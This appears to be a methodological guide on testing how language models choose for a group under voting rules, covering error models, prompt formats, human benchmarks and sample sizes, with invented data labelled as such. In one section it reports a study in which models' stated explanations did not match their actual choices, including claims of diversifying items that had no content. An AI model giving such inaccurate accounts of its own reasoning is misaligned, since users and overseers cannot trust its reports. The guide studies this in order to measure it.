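With a little algebra, a tester can separate random errors from rule choice. Assume that the arbiter picks an option completely at random with probability e. Otherwise it follows one of the rules on the tester's list, choosing rule r with weight w_r, and the weights add up to 1. With m options, the probability that it answers x is

P(x) = (1 − e) × (total weight of the rules that elect x) + e/m.

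The probability e that the arbiter picks at random can be calculated from its accuracy on agreement profiles, where all the rules elect the same option. On these profiles, the arbiter is wrong only when it picks at random and picks a wrong option. With three options, its accuracy is 1 − e + e/3, or 1 − 2e/3. If an arbiter is right on 92% of agreement profiles, then e = 0.12.

The following data are invented. On Profile 4, the same arbiter answers A in 20% of runs, B in 64% and C in 16%. Random picks contribute 4 points to each option, and the rules account for the remaining 88%:

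- Plurality: (0.20 − 0.04) / 0.88 = 0.18
- Borda or Copeland: (0.64 − 0.04) / 0.88 = 0.68
- Instant runoff: (0.16 − 0.04) / 0.88 = 0.14

Dividing the 0.68 between Borda and Copeland requires another profile. If 20 voters rank the options ACB and 30 rank them BAC, Borda elects A by 70 points to 60, while the other three rules elect B. Suppose the arbiter answers A in 48% of runs, B in 48% and C in 4%. Borda's weight is then (0.48 − 0.04) / 0.88 = 0.50, which leaves 0.18 for Copeland.

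These estimates are less exact than they look. The margin of error for the weight of 0.68 would be about 0.11 if the 64% came from 100 runs, and about 0.05 if it came from 400. An estimated weight is negative when an option's share is below e/m. This may be noise if the weight is only slightly negative, but a clearly negative weight means that the model is wrong.

The weights also don't show when the arbiter switches rules. It might switch between runs of one prompt, or follow different rules on different profiles, as Claude and Qwen may have done in Du's test. The tester should therefore run each of several conflict profiles many times, and estimate the weights for each profile before pooling them.

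### Testing the assumptions about errors

The calculation assumes that errors fall evenly on all the options and are equally common on agreement and conflict profiles. Both assumptions can fail. The table shows what the same invented answers on Profile 4 would imply under different assumptions:

| Errors | Plurality | Borda or Copeland | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly, e = 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
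| Always the first option listed, e = 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Spread evenly, e = 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Measured separately for each named rule | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The second row assumes that an arbiter picks the first option when it isn't following a rule. Profile 4 always lists the car park first, so the weight for plurality drops by half. The tester can check for this position effect by sorting the wrong answers on agreement profiles by the position of the chosen option. If errors are uniform, each of the two losing options should be chosen about 4% of the time, regardless of position. Rotating the options on the conflict profiles spreads any position effect evenly across them, which makes the original calculation more reliable.

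The third row deals with difficulty. Agreement profiles often have an option that wins by a large margin, so an arbiter may make fewer mistakes on them than on a conflict profile. The tester can match the margins of the two sets, or tell the arbiter which rule to use on the conflict profile and measure the error rate there. An accuracy of 80% would mean e = 0.30.

But instant runoff takes more steps than plurality, so one error rate may not suit every rule. The last row uses a separate set of answers for each named rule, again invented:

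| Rule named in the prompt | Answers A | Answers B | Answers C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Borda | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| Instant runoff | 14% | 6% | 80% |

The tester then looks for the weights that combine these three rows into the observed 20%, 64% and 16%. Weights of 0.16, 0.67 and 0.17 give option A 0.96 × 0.16 + 0.03 × 0.67 + 0.14 × 0.17, or about 0.20. Instant runoff now has slightly more weight than plurality. Plurality was ahead in the first calculation because some of the answers that looked like plurality were instant runoffs done incorrectly. This version is the most convincing of the four, though it assumes that the arbiter makes the same mistakes with a rule it has chosen as with one it was told to use.

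Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, used a similar error model to classify people. They assumed that each person follows one rule but, with some probability, picks at random among three options. They found the rule and error rate that best explained each person's choices on 17 profiles. The average error rate was 0.10, and 42% of the 405 people made choices that fitted their rule perfectly.

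To see how well a rule could fit by luck, the researchers ran the same procedure on 4,000 simulated people who always chose at random. It estimated their average error rate at 0.46, when the true rate was 1. With dozens of rules to choose from, some rule will fit almost any set of answers fairly well. A tester should put random answers through the same calculation and treat an arbiter's rule as real only if it fits the arbiter's answers much better than the best-fitting rules fit the random ones.

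A rule missing from the list is harder to detect. Ambuehl and Bernheim looked for groups of people whose choices resembled each other more than they resembled any listed rule. The largest group contained 19 people, and its pattern differed from a listed rule on only one of the 17 profiles. Someone testing an arbiter can run the same check on answers from different prompts or models.

### Stated reasons as evidence

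Asking the arbiter which rule it used would be much easier than inferring it. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) compared models' recommendations with the reasons the models gave. The study used 1,500 invented groups of four people, with random ratings from 0 to 100 for 25, 50 or 75 items. In response to a prompt that named no rule, four models of 8 to 14 billion parameters each recommended ten items per group and explained how they had chosen them.

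The researchers scored how closely each list matched the top ten under four rules, with 1 as a perfect match. With 25 items, Gemma 3's lists scored 0.95 on the rule that ranks items by their highest single rating and 0.91 on the rule that ranks them by total rating. But 74% of its explanations described the method as averaging the ratings, which would give the same order as the total. Llama 3.1's lists scored 0.92 on the total-rating rule, the highest of any model on that rule, but 76% of its explanations referred only to popularity without defining it, such as by saying that the group liked an item.

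With more items, Llama's explanations became more precise while its choices moved further from what they described:

| Llama 3.1 | 25 items | 50 items | 75 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that mention averaging | 21% | 41% | 74% |
| Explanations that mention similarity | 26% | 43% | 75% |
| Match with the highest total | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Longer lists are harder, so the match may be falling because of errors rather than a change of method. Statements in Mistral's output that its list was made diverse rose from 11% to 64% over the same range, although the items were identified only by number and had no subject matter to diversify.

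The match scores are weak evidence of which rule a model follows. An item with a high total tends to have a high maximum as well, and even random lists of ten scored about 0.67 when there were only 25 items. Gemma's gap of 0.04 between two rules is therefore much weaker evidence than a choice on a conflict profile. The explanations are also hard to score exactly. Software sorted them by keywords, and its labels agreed substantially but not perfectly with a manual check of 100. Newer models may give better explanations. In the one conflict that Du presents in detail, all three models gave reasons that fit the options they chose.

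An arbiter's stated reason can fit one choice but fail to predict the next. On Profile 4, an arbiter might say that it chose the garden because the garden wins every head-to-head contest. The garden does win them all, but it also has the most Borda points and no last places. The tester can check whether the stated reason predicts the arbiter's choice on the profile with 20 ACB and 30 BAC ballots, where B is the head-to-head winner and A is the Borda winner. If the arbiter chooses A, its stated reason didn't describe its method.

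Written calculations are more useful than a general reason because software can check statements such as "The garden has 110 points." A wrong total may explain a surprising answer. But asking for an explanation can change the choice, so if the real arbiter won't have to give one, the tester should also run the prompt without that request.

### How people choose for a group

A tester may also want to know whether an arbiter chooses as people would. In *Social Preferences over Ordinal Outcomes* (American Economic Review, 2026), Ambuehl and Bernheim put 405 students in Zurich in the arbiter's position. Each student chose one of three work assignments for a group of five online workers, knowing only how each worker ranked the three assignments. Students saw abstract symbols in place of the assignments, so they couldn't favour one for their own reasons. Any decision might have affected a real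 group.

The main analysis describes many rules with one number, s, the value of a second place when a first place is worth 1 and a last place 0. Plurality has s = 0 and Borda has s = ½. If s = 1, only last places matter, and the winner is the option with the fewest of them. On Profile 4, A scores 40, B scores 20 + 70s and C scores 30 + 20s, so B wins whenever s is above 2/7. An arbiter that chooses B there could be following Borda or a rule that favours compromise even more.

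Profiles with a unanimous second choice distinguish between these rules. If two people rank the options ABC and three rank them CBA, B scores 5s and C scores 3, so B wins only if s is above 0.6. Among the students, 61% chose B, even though a majority ranked C first. With one ABC and four CBA ballots, B wins only if s is above 0.8, and 29% still chose it.

Overall, the best-fitting rule for 62.5% of the students gave a second place more than half the value of a first. About 1% followed plurality, just under 5% followed a runoff rule, and fewer than 5% followed the basic rule based on head-to-head majorities. When the researchers allowed every rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, that last share rose to 10.6%. This low share is striking because many voting theorists take the Condorcet winner as the standard.

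The students' choices depended partly on which of three displays of the rankings they saw. The overall pattern was similar in all three, but Borda was more common than a rule close to s = 1 in two of them and less common in the third, which listed the people who had put each option in each place.

Removing information had a far larger effect. One group had an ABC ballot, an ACB ballot and three BAC ballots. Given all three options, 63% of the students chose A and 36.5% chose B. When C was no longer available but still appeared in the rankings, 57% chose A and 43% chose B. When C was removed from the rankings too, the students saw only that three people preferred B and two preferred A, and 99% chose B. They had apparently used C to judge how much each person would mind losing. An arbiter that receives only pairwise tallies can't make that inference, so if its answer differs from the one it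 gives with full ballots, the change might match what people would do.

People with political experience choose similarly. For *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023) surveyed 423 members of Germany's federal and state parliaments. Five citizens had ranked three anonymous foundations, and the politicians chose on their behalf which one should receive €30. When three citizens ranked them ABC and two ranked them BCA, about three quarters of the politicians chose B over A, the majority's favourite. When four citizens ranked A first and B second, and one had the opposite ranking, a quarter still chose B.

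The researchers assigned 73% of the politicians to a rule with some value of s, and 82% of those had s above ½. Politicians from centrist parties showed the strongest preference for compromise. The general public's choices didn't differ significantly from the politicians'.

The politicians chose the compromise more often than they would have if they were simply maximising total benefit as they saw it. Many also estimated how much a citizen would pay for a donation to each foundation. The average was about €18 for the citizen's first choice, €6 for the second and slightly below zero for the last. If they had always picked the option with the highest total by their own estimates, they would have chosen the majority's favourite 64% of the time and the compromise 30% of the time. They actually chose the majority's favourite 41% of the time and the compromise 56% of the time.

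An arbiter can take the same tests. Five ballots are easy to read correctly, so these profiles don't need wide margins, but the tester should change the labels and the order because the originals are published. The participants' answers can't show which rule is right for a group, and they aren't directly comparable with Du's results, because Du's models saw ratings and the participants saw rankings. They are still a better guide to public opinion than guesswork. In the German study, members of the public underestimated how often both politicians and other members of the public would choose the compromise, even though they could earn money for accurate guesses.

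## Running a comparison of formats from start to finish

No published experiment seems to have presented the same profiles to one arbiter as ballots, tallies, prose and simulated people. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* comes closest, but its three formats are all layouts of the full ratings. Du also kept the ratings in every prompt and changed only the options. The design below is therefore a proposal that combines methods researchers have used separately.

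### A chain of four prompts

Replacing a ballot list with a paragraph of prose changes several things at once. The paragraph does the arbiter's counting, removes the individual ballots and puts the numbers into sentences. If the answer changes, the tester can't tell which of these mattered, so it is better to change one thing at a time:

| Prompt | What the arbiter reads | Change from the prompt above |
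|---|---|---|
| Ballots | One line per voter, such as "Voter 1: B > C > A" | |
| Ballots and tallies | The same lines, followed by first-choice counts, a pairwise tally and Borda scores | Software has done the counting |
| Tallies | Only the three sets of counts | The ballots are gone |
| Prose | The same counts in full sentences | The numbers are in sentences |

The request at the end must be identical in all four. Within a profile, the options should keep the same letters and order throughout the chain, and the counts should keep the same order. The tester can vary the letters and both orders between profiles.

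Adding tallies to the ballots tells the arbiter nothing it couldn't have worked out from the ballots. If its choice changes, the tallies have either corrected a miscount or drawn its attention to particular facts. To find out which, the tester can run both prompts again with a named rule, so that each choice can be checked against the rule's result. If the arbiter is nearly always right with the ballots alone, miscounting can't explain much of the change.

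**From ballots and tallies to tallies alone.** With three options, the first-choice counts and the pairwise tally together determine the grouped ballots, so removing the ballots loses no information that an anonymous rule needs. If the choice changes, this suggests that the arbiter had noticed something easier to see in the ballots, such as that nobody ranks the garden last. With four or more options, the tallies can be insufficient for instant runoff, so the change could also be due to lost information.

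**From tallies to prose.** Using a template to turn the tallies into prose that includes every number changes only the presentation. A further version can replace the numbers with words such as "most" and "some" to show how much the arbiter relied on the exact figures.

An experiment on restaurant reviews illustrates how much detail such words can omit. Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026), in *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*, had language models rate reviews of four restaurants in London and twelve in Madrid on a scale of five verbal terms. Rounding to the nearest term at every stage of combining the ratings left at most two distinct results. A summary that calls all three options "fairly popular" would give an arbiter just as little basis for choosing between them.

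### Tallies as a nudge

A display can push people towards one type of rule by making the information that rule uses easier to see, even if the tally it shows is correct. Ambuehl and Bernheim worried about this when they asked people to choose for a group. Their screens had buttons that let participants hide one option and see the head-to-head result between the other two.

A prompt has no buttons, so the tester should print all three kinds of count, each on its own line. The tester should use each of the six possible line orders equally often across the profiles.

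Even this set of statistics favours some options over others. On Profile 1, the neighbourhood vote, the garden (B) leads on two of the three statistics and the car park (A) on the other, while the playground (C), the instant-runoff winner, leads on none. Adding the result of each runoff round would help C, but then somebody could reasonably ask for last-place counts too. Since every selection of statistics has this problem, the tester should measure how much the selection sways the arbiter. Two extra prompts are enough for a start, one giving the ballots with only the first-choice counts and the other giving the ballots with only the pairwise tally. If the arbiter moves towards the plurality winner with the first and the Condorcet winner with the second, its decision depends on which statistics the tester chose.

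### Simulated people with fixed ballots

The tester should study the simulated people in a separate comparison that starts from the ballots. The tester adds a short description to each voter's line, changes nothing else, and compares the model's answers with those for the ballots without descriptions. Assigning the descriptions at random prevents them from systematically matching the ballots.

If a model wrote the ballots instead, the group's preferences would change along with the format. Realistic ranking questions did not make such ballots accurate when Jang and colleagues tried them with GPT-6-sol. They gave its personas the original survey questions, with five to nine options each, and asked for a first and second choice. On the seven questions that allowed a comparison, the personas' answers differed from the population's by an average of 31 percentage points, or 33 with the options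 shuffled, compared with 29 for the simpler two-way questions.

On one question about housing, 98.8% of the personas put the same policy in their top two, compared with 33.7% of real respondents. In a group of 21, that would be nearly everyone compared with about seven people. A profile built from the personas' answers would probably have an obvious winner under every rule, making it useless for studying conflict.

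### Choosing the profiles

The main measure here is the share of profiles on which the arbiter chooses the Condorcet winner. Every profile in the main set therefore needs a Condorcet winner, and it should differ from the plurality winner so that the tester can detect a move between the two. The tester should also include some agreement profiles, where the two winners are the same and no format should move the answer away from that winner.

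Very small groups don't offer enough variety. For five people and three options, Ambuehl and Bernheim count only 42 profiles that differ in more than the names of the people or options, and they used the 17 that best distinguished between rules. With 21 voters there are about 11,000 such profiles, which leaves plenty after the tester discards ties and agreement profiles.

### Sample size for a paired test

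Each participant in Ambuehl and Bernheim's experiment saw only one of the three displays. If each prompt starts a new conversation, a language model arbiter has no access to earlier versions of a profile, so the tester can present the same profile in every format. The comparison is then *paired*, so differences in difficulty between profiles mostly cancel out.

The usual test for paired yes-or-no results is *McNemar's test*, which Du also used. It uses only the profiles where changing the format changed whether the arbiter chose the Condorcet winner. A change from A to C when B is the Condorcet winner therefore doesn't count. If the format has no net effect, the arbiter should switch to the Condorcet winner about as often as it switches away.

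Let p be the share of profiles that switch in either direction and d the net shift. Scoring each profile +1 for a switch to the Condorcet winner, −1 for a switch away and 0 otherwise gives an average of d and a variance of p − d². If there were no net shift, the variance would be p. The number of profiles needed is therefore approximately

n = (z₁√p + z₂√(p − d²))² / d²

where z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size d.

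Suppose that 20% of profiles switch and the net shift is 8 points, so 14% switch to the Condorcet winner and 6% switch away. Then

n = (1.96 × 0.447 + 0.842 × 0.440)² / 0.0064 ≈ 243.

The number rises quickly if the shift is smaller or more answers change:

| Profiles that switch | Net shift of 8 points | Net shift of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 121 | 489 |
| 20% | 243 | 979 |
| 40% | 489 | 1,960 |

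A pilot run is the best way to guess p, because it can vary a lot even for one model. Du's 95% intervals for the shift in GPT-5.6 Sol's choices between the unspecified and delegated prompts were −17.2 to −10.4 points with random ratings and −2.5 to +7.6 points with film ratings. Their widths imply that about 18% of the choices switched with random ratings and 39% with film ratings, though almost all of the film switches cancelled each other out.

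McNemar's test would miss an effect of that kind, so the tester should also compare the total share of changed answers with the repeat rate and look at each rule's winner separately.

Two adjustments raise the figure of 243. The formula is an approximation, and the exact version of the test needs about 270 profiles. A chain of four prompts also has three contrasts, so there are three opportunities for a positive result to arise by chance. Du used *Holm's correction*, which for three tests compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05. To reach 80% power at the strictest of these levels, the approximate formula gives about 325 profiles, and the exact test would need more.

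These must be different profiles, because 243 runs on Profile 1 would show precisely how an arbiter handles that profile but very little about how it handles others. For a fixed number of calls, running many profiles once each gives a more precise average than running a few profiles several times each.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found something similar with their reviews. With ten runs per review, random variation between runs added at most 4.3% as much variance to the winner's lead as redrawing the participants did, and one to five runs were enough to keep that figure below 10%. The figure could be higher for an arbiter, because an arbiter makes a single choice per profile, while their systems averaged the ratings of dozens of reviews per restaurant.

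### A worked example

Suppose that a tester puts 300 conflict profiles through every prompt without naming a rule. Each has 21 voters and three options. The results below are invented, and the intervals are 95% intervals in percentage points:

| Prompt | Chose the Condorcet winner | Compared with | Switched to it | Switched away | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 162 (54%) | | | | |
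| Ballots, run again | 160 (53%) | Ballots | 20 | 22 | −1 (−5 to +4) |
| Ballots and tallies | 186 (62%) | Ballots | 42 | 18 | +8 (+3 to +13) |
| Tallies | 189 (63%) | Ballots and tallies | 21 | 18 | +1 (−3 to +5) |
| Prose | 162 (54%) | Tallies | 12 | 39 | −9 (−14 to −4) |
| Simulated people | 159 (53%) | Ballots | 24 | 27 | −1 (−6 to +4) |

The chain shows two shifts in opposite directions. A tester who had tried only the ballots and the prose would have found 54% both times and might have concluded that the format made no difference.

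Adding the tallies raised the share by 8 points. Suppose that the arbiter, when told to use Borda, Copeland or instant runoff, was right on 97% of these profiles with the ballots alone and 99% with the tallies added. Better counting would then explain at most about 2 of the 8 points, if the arbiter is equally accurate with a rule it chooses for itself. Suppose also that the share was 47% with only the first-choice counts beside the ballots and 68% with only the pairwise tally. That would be strong evidence of a nudge, but it wouldn't show that the tallies had improved the decisions, since the Condorcet winner is only one standard of a good choice.

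Removing the ballots made little difference. The data are still compatible with a shift of up to 5 points, so it is fair to conclude only that there was no large effect.

The fall with prose needs a closer look, because the paragraphs contained the same numbers as the tallies. The tester can divide the profiles by which count came first:

| Count that came first | Tallies | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| First choices (100 profiles) | 62% | 42% |
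| Head to head (100 profiles) | 64% | 60% |
| Borda scores (100 profiles) | 63% | 60% |

Most of the fall came from paragraphs that opened with first choices. The order hardly mattered when the counts were on separate lines, so this arbiter seems to give extra weight to the opening sentence of a paragraph. With 100 profiles per group, the 18-point gap between the first two kinds of paragraph has a margin of error of about 14 points. The tester should repeat the comparison on new profiles before relying on it.

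The simulated people produced no clear net shift, but the arbiter may still have used the descriptions. If it favoured shopkeepers, that bias would help the Condorcet winner on some profiles and hurt it on others, because the descriptions were assigned at random. The tester should check directly whether the arbiter picks the shopkeeper's first choice more often than the first choices of voters with other descriptions.

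### Profiles 1 and 2 as a check

Profile 1 is a conflict profile and Profile 2 an agreement profile, but they share a pairwise tally, so a prompt with only that tally is identical for both, down to the last character. (The full tallies don't work for this check, because they include first-choice counts, which differ.) Suppose that the arbiter chooses B this often in 100 runs of each prompt:

| Prompt | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
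|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 55 | 97 |
| Ballots and pairwise tally | 61 | 98 |
| Pairwise tally alone | 96 | 95 |

The last row can differ only by chance. A gap of 20 would mean something had gone wrong with the test, such as ballots left in one prompt or a model update between the two sets of runs.

The arbiter treated the groups very differently when it had the ballots, which it couldn't do without them. On Profile 1, the choice of B rose by only 6 when the tally was added beside the ballots, then by another 35 when the ballots were removed, so most of the change came from losing information. If B had reached 90 with the ballots still in the prompt, the nudge would have been the better explanation.

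### Reading the results

The patterns below can occur together, so each row suggests a further check:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| The choice changes when the ballots disappear, and Profiles 1 and 2 get different answers with ballots but the same answer with the pairwise tally | Information loss | Add the missing first-choice counts and see whether the original choices return |
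| With a named rule, accuracy is low with the ballots and rises when correct tallies appear | Counting error | Use the separate counting tests to find the step that fails |
| The facts stay the same, but the choice depends on which option, ballot or count comes first | Order effect | Compare the change with the repeat rate, using all the orders |
| The arbiter applies named rules correctly, but its free choices move from one rule's winner to another's | Rule choice | Estimate the weight of each rule with the mixture model |
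| The answer changes no more often than when the same prompt runs twice, and no option gains | Ordinary variation | Add profiles if a smaller effect would matter |

The order of information can also affect which voting rule the arbiter applies. In the worked example, opening a paragraph with first choices moved the arbiter away from the Condorcet winner, perhaps because it began judging the options by first choices. If the group has a rule in mind, the prompt should name it. Otherwise, the tester can randomise the order and report how much it affects the decision.

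### What to disclose

Someone else should be able to repeat the comparison and reach their own conclusion about it. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* calls it crucial to report how a prompt formats the data. A complete account includes:

- **The prompts.** Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues publish templates with marked places for the ballots, the rule and the tie-break order. A report should also print at least one finished prompt per format, because a template doesn't show how the ballots looked.
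- **The profiles.** Readers need the ballots, how the tester generated or selected them, and the winner and margin under each rule.
- **The model.** This means the exact version, the dates, the settings and any tools. A name may not be enough. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues used two different files called Gemma 4 E4B, because the one for Madrid was a republished version.
- **The summaries and descriptions.** The report should say who or what wrote them, and how the tester checked them against the ballots.
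- **The order.** It should state how the tester arranged the voters, options, letters and counts, and whether the arrangement stayed the same across formats.
- **Missing answers.** An arbiter may refuse, name two options or ask the group what it wants. Du's paired comparison for GPT with random ratings kept 529 of 600 profiles, because it needed one of the two rules' winners under both conditions. The tester should decide how to treat such cases before the test and report their number for each format.
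- **The coding.** The tester should score the chosen option and not the stated reason, since Waterschoot and colleagues found that the two often don't match. In Du's study, software compared each choice with the winners, which the automated judge that read the answers never saw.
- **The changes.** Percentages alone hide switches that cancel out. Each contrast needs the number of switches in both directions, the repeat rate and an interval for the net shift.
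- **The plan.** The report should list every contrast the tester ran, including those that showed nothing, and say which ones the tester chose before seeing any results.
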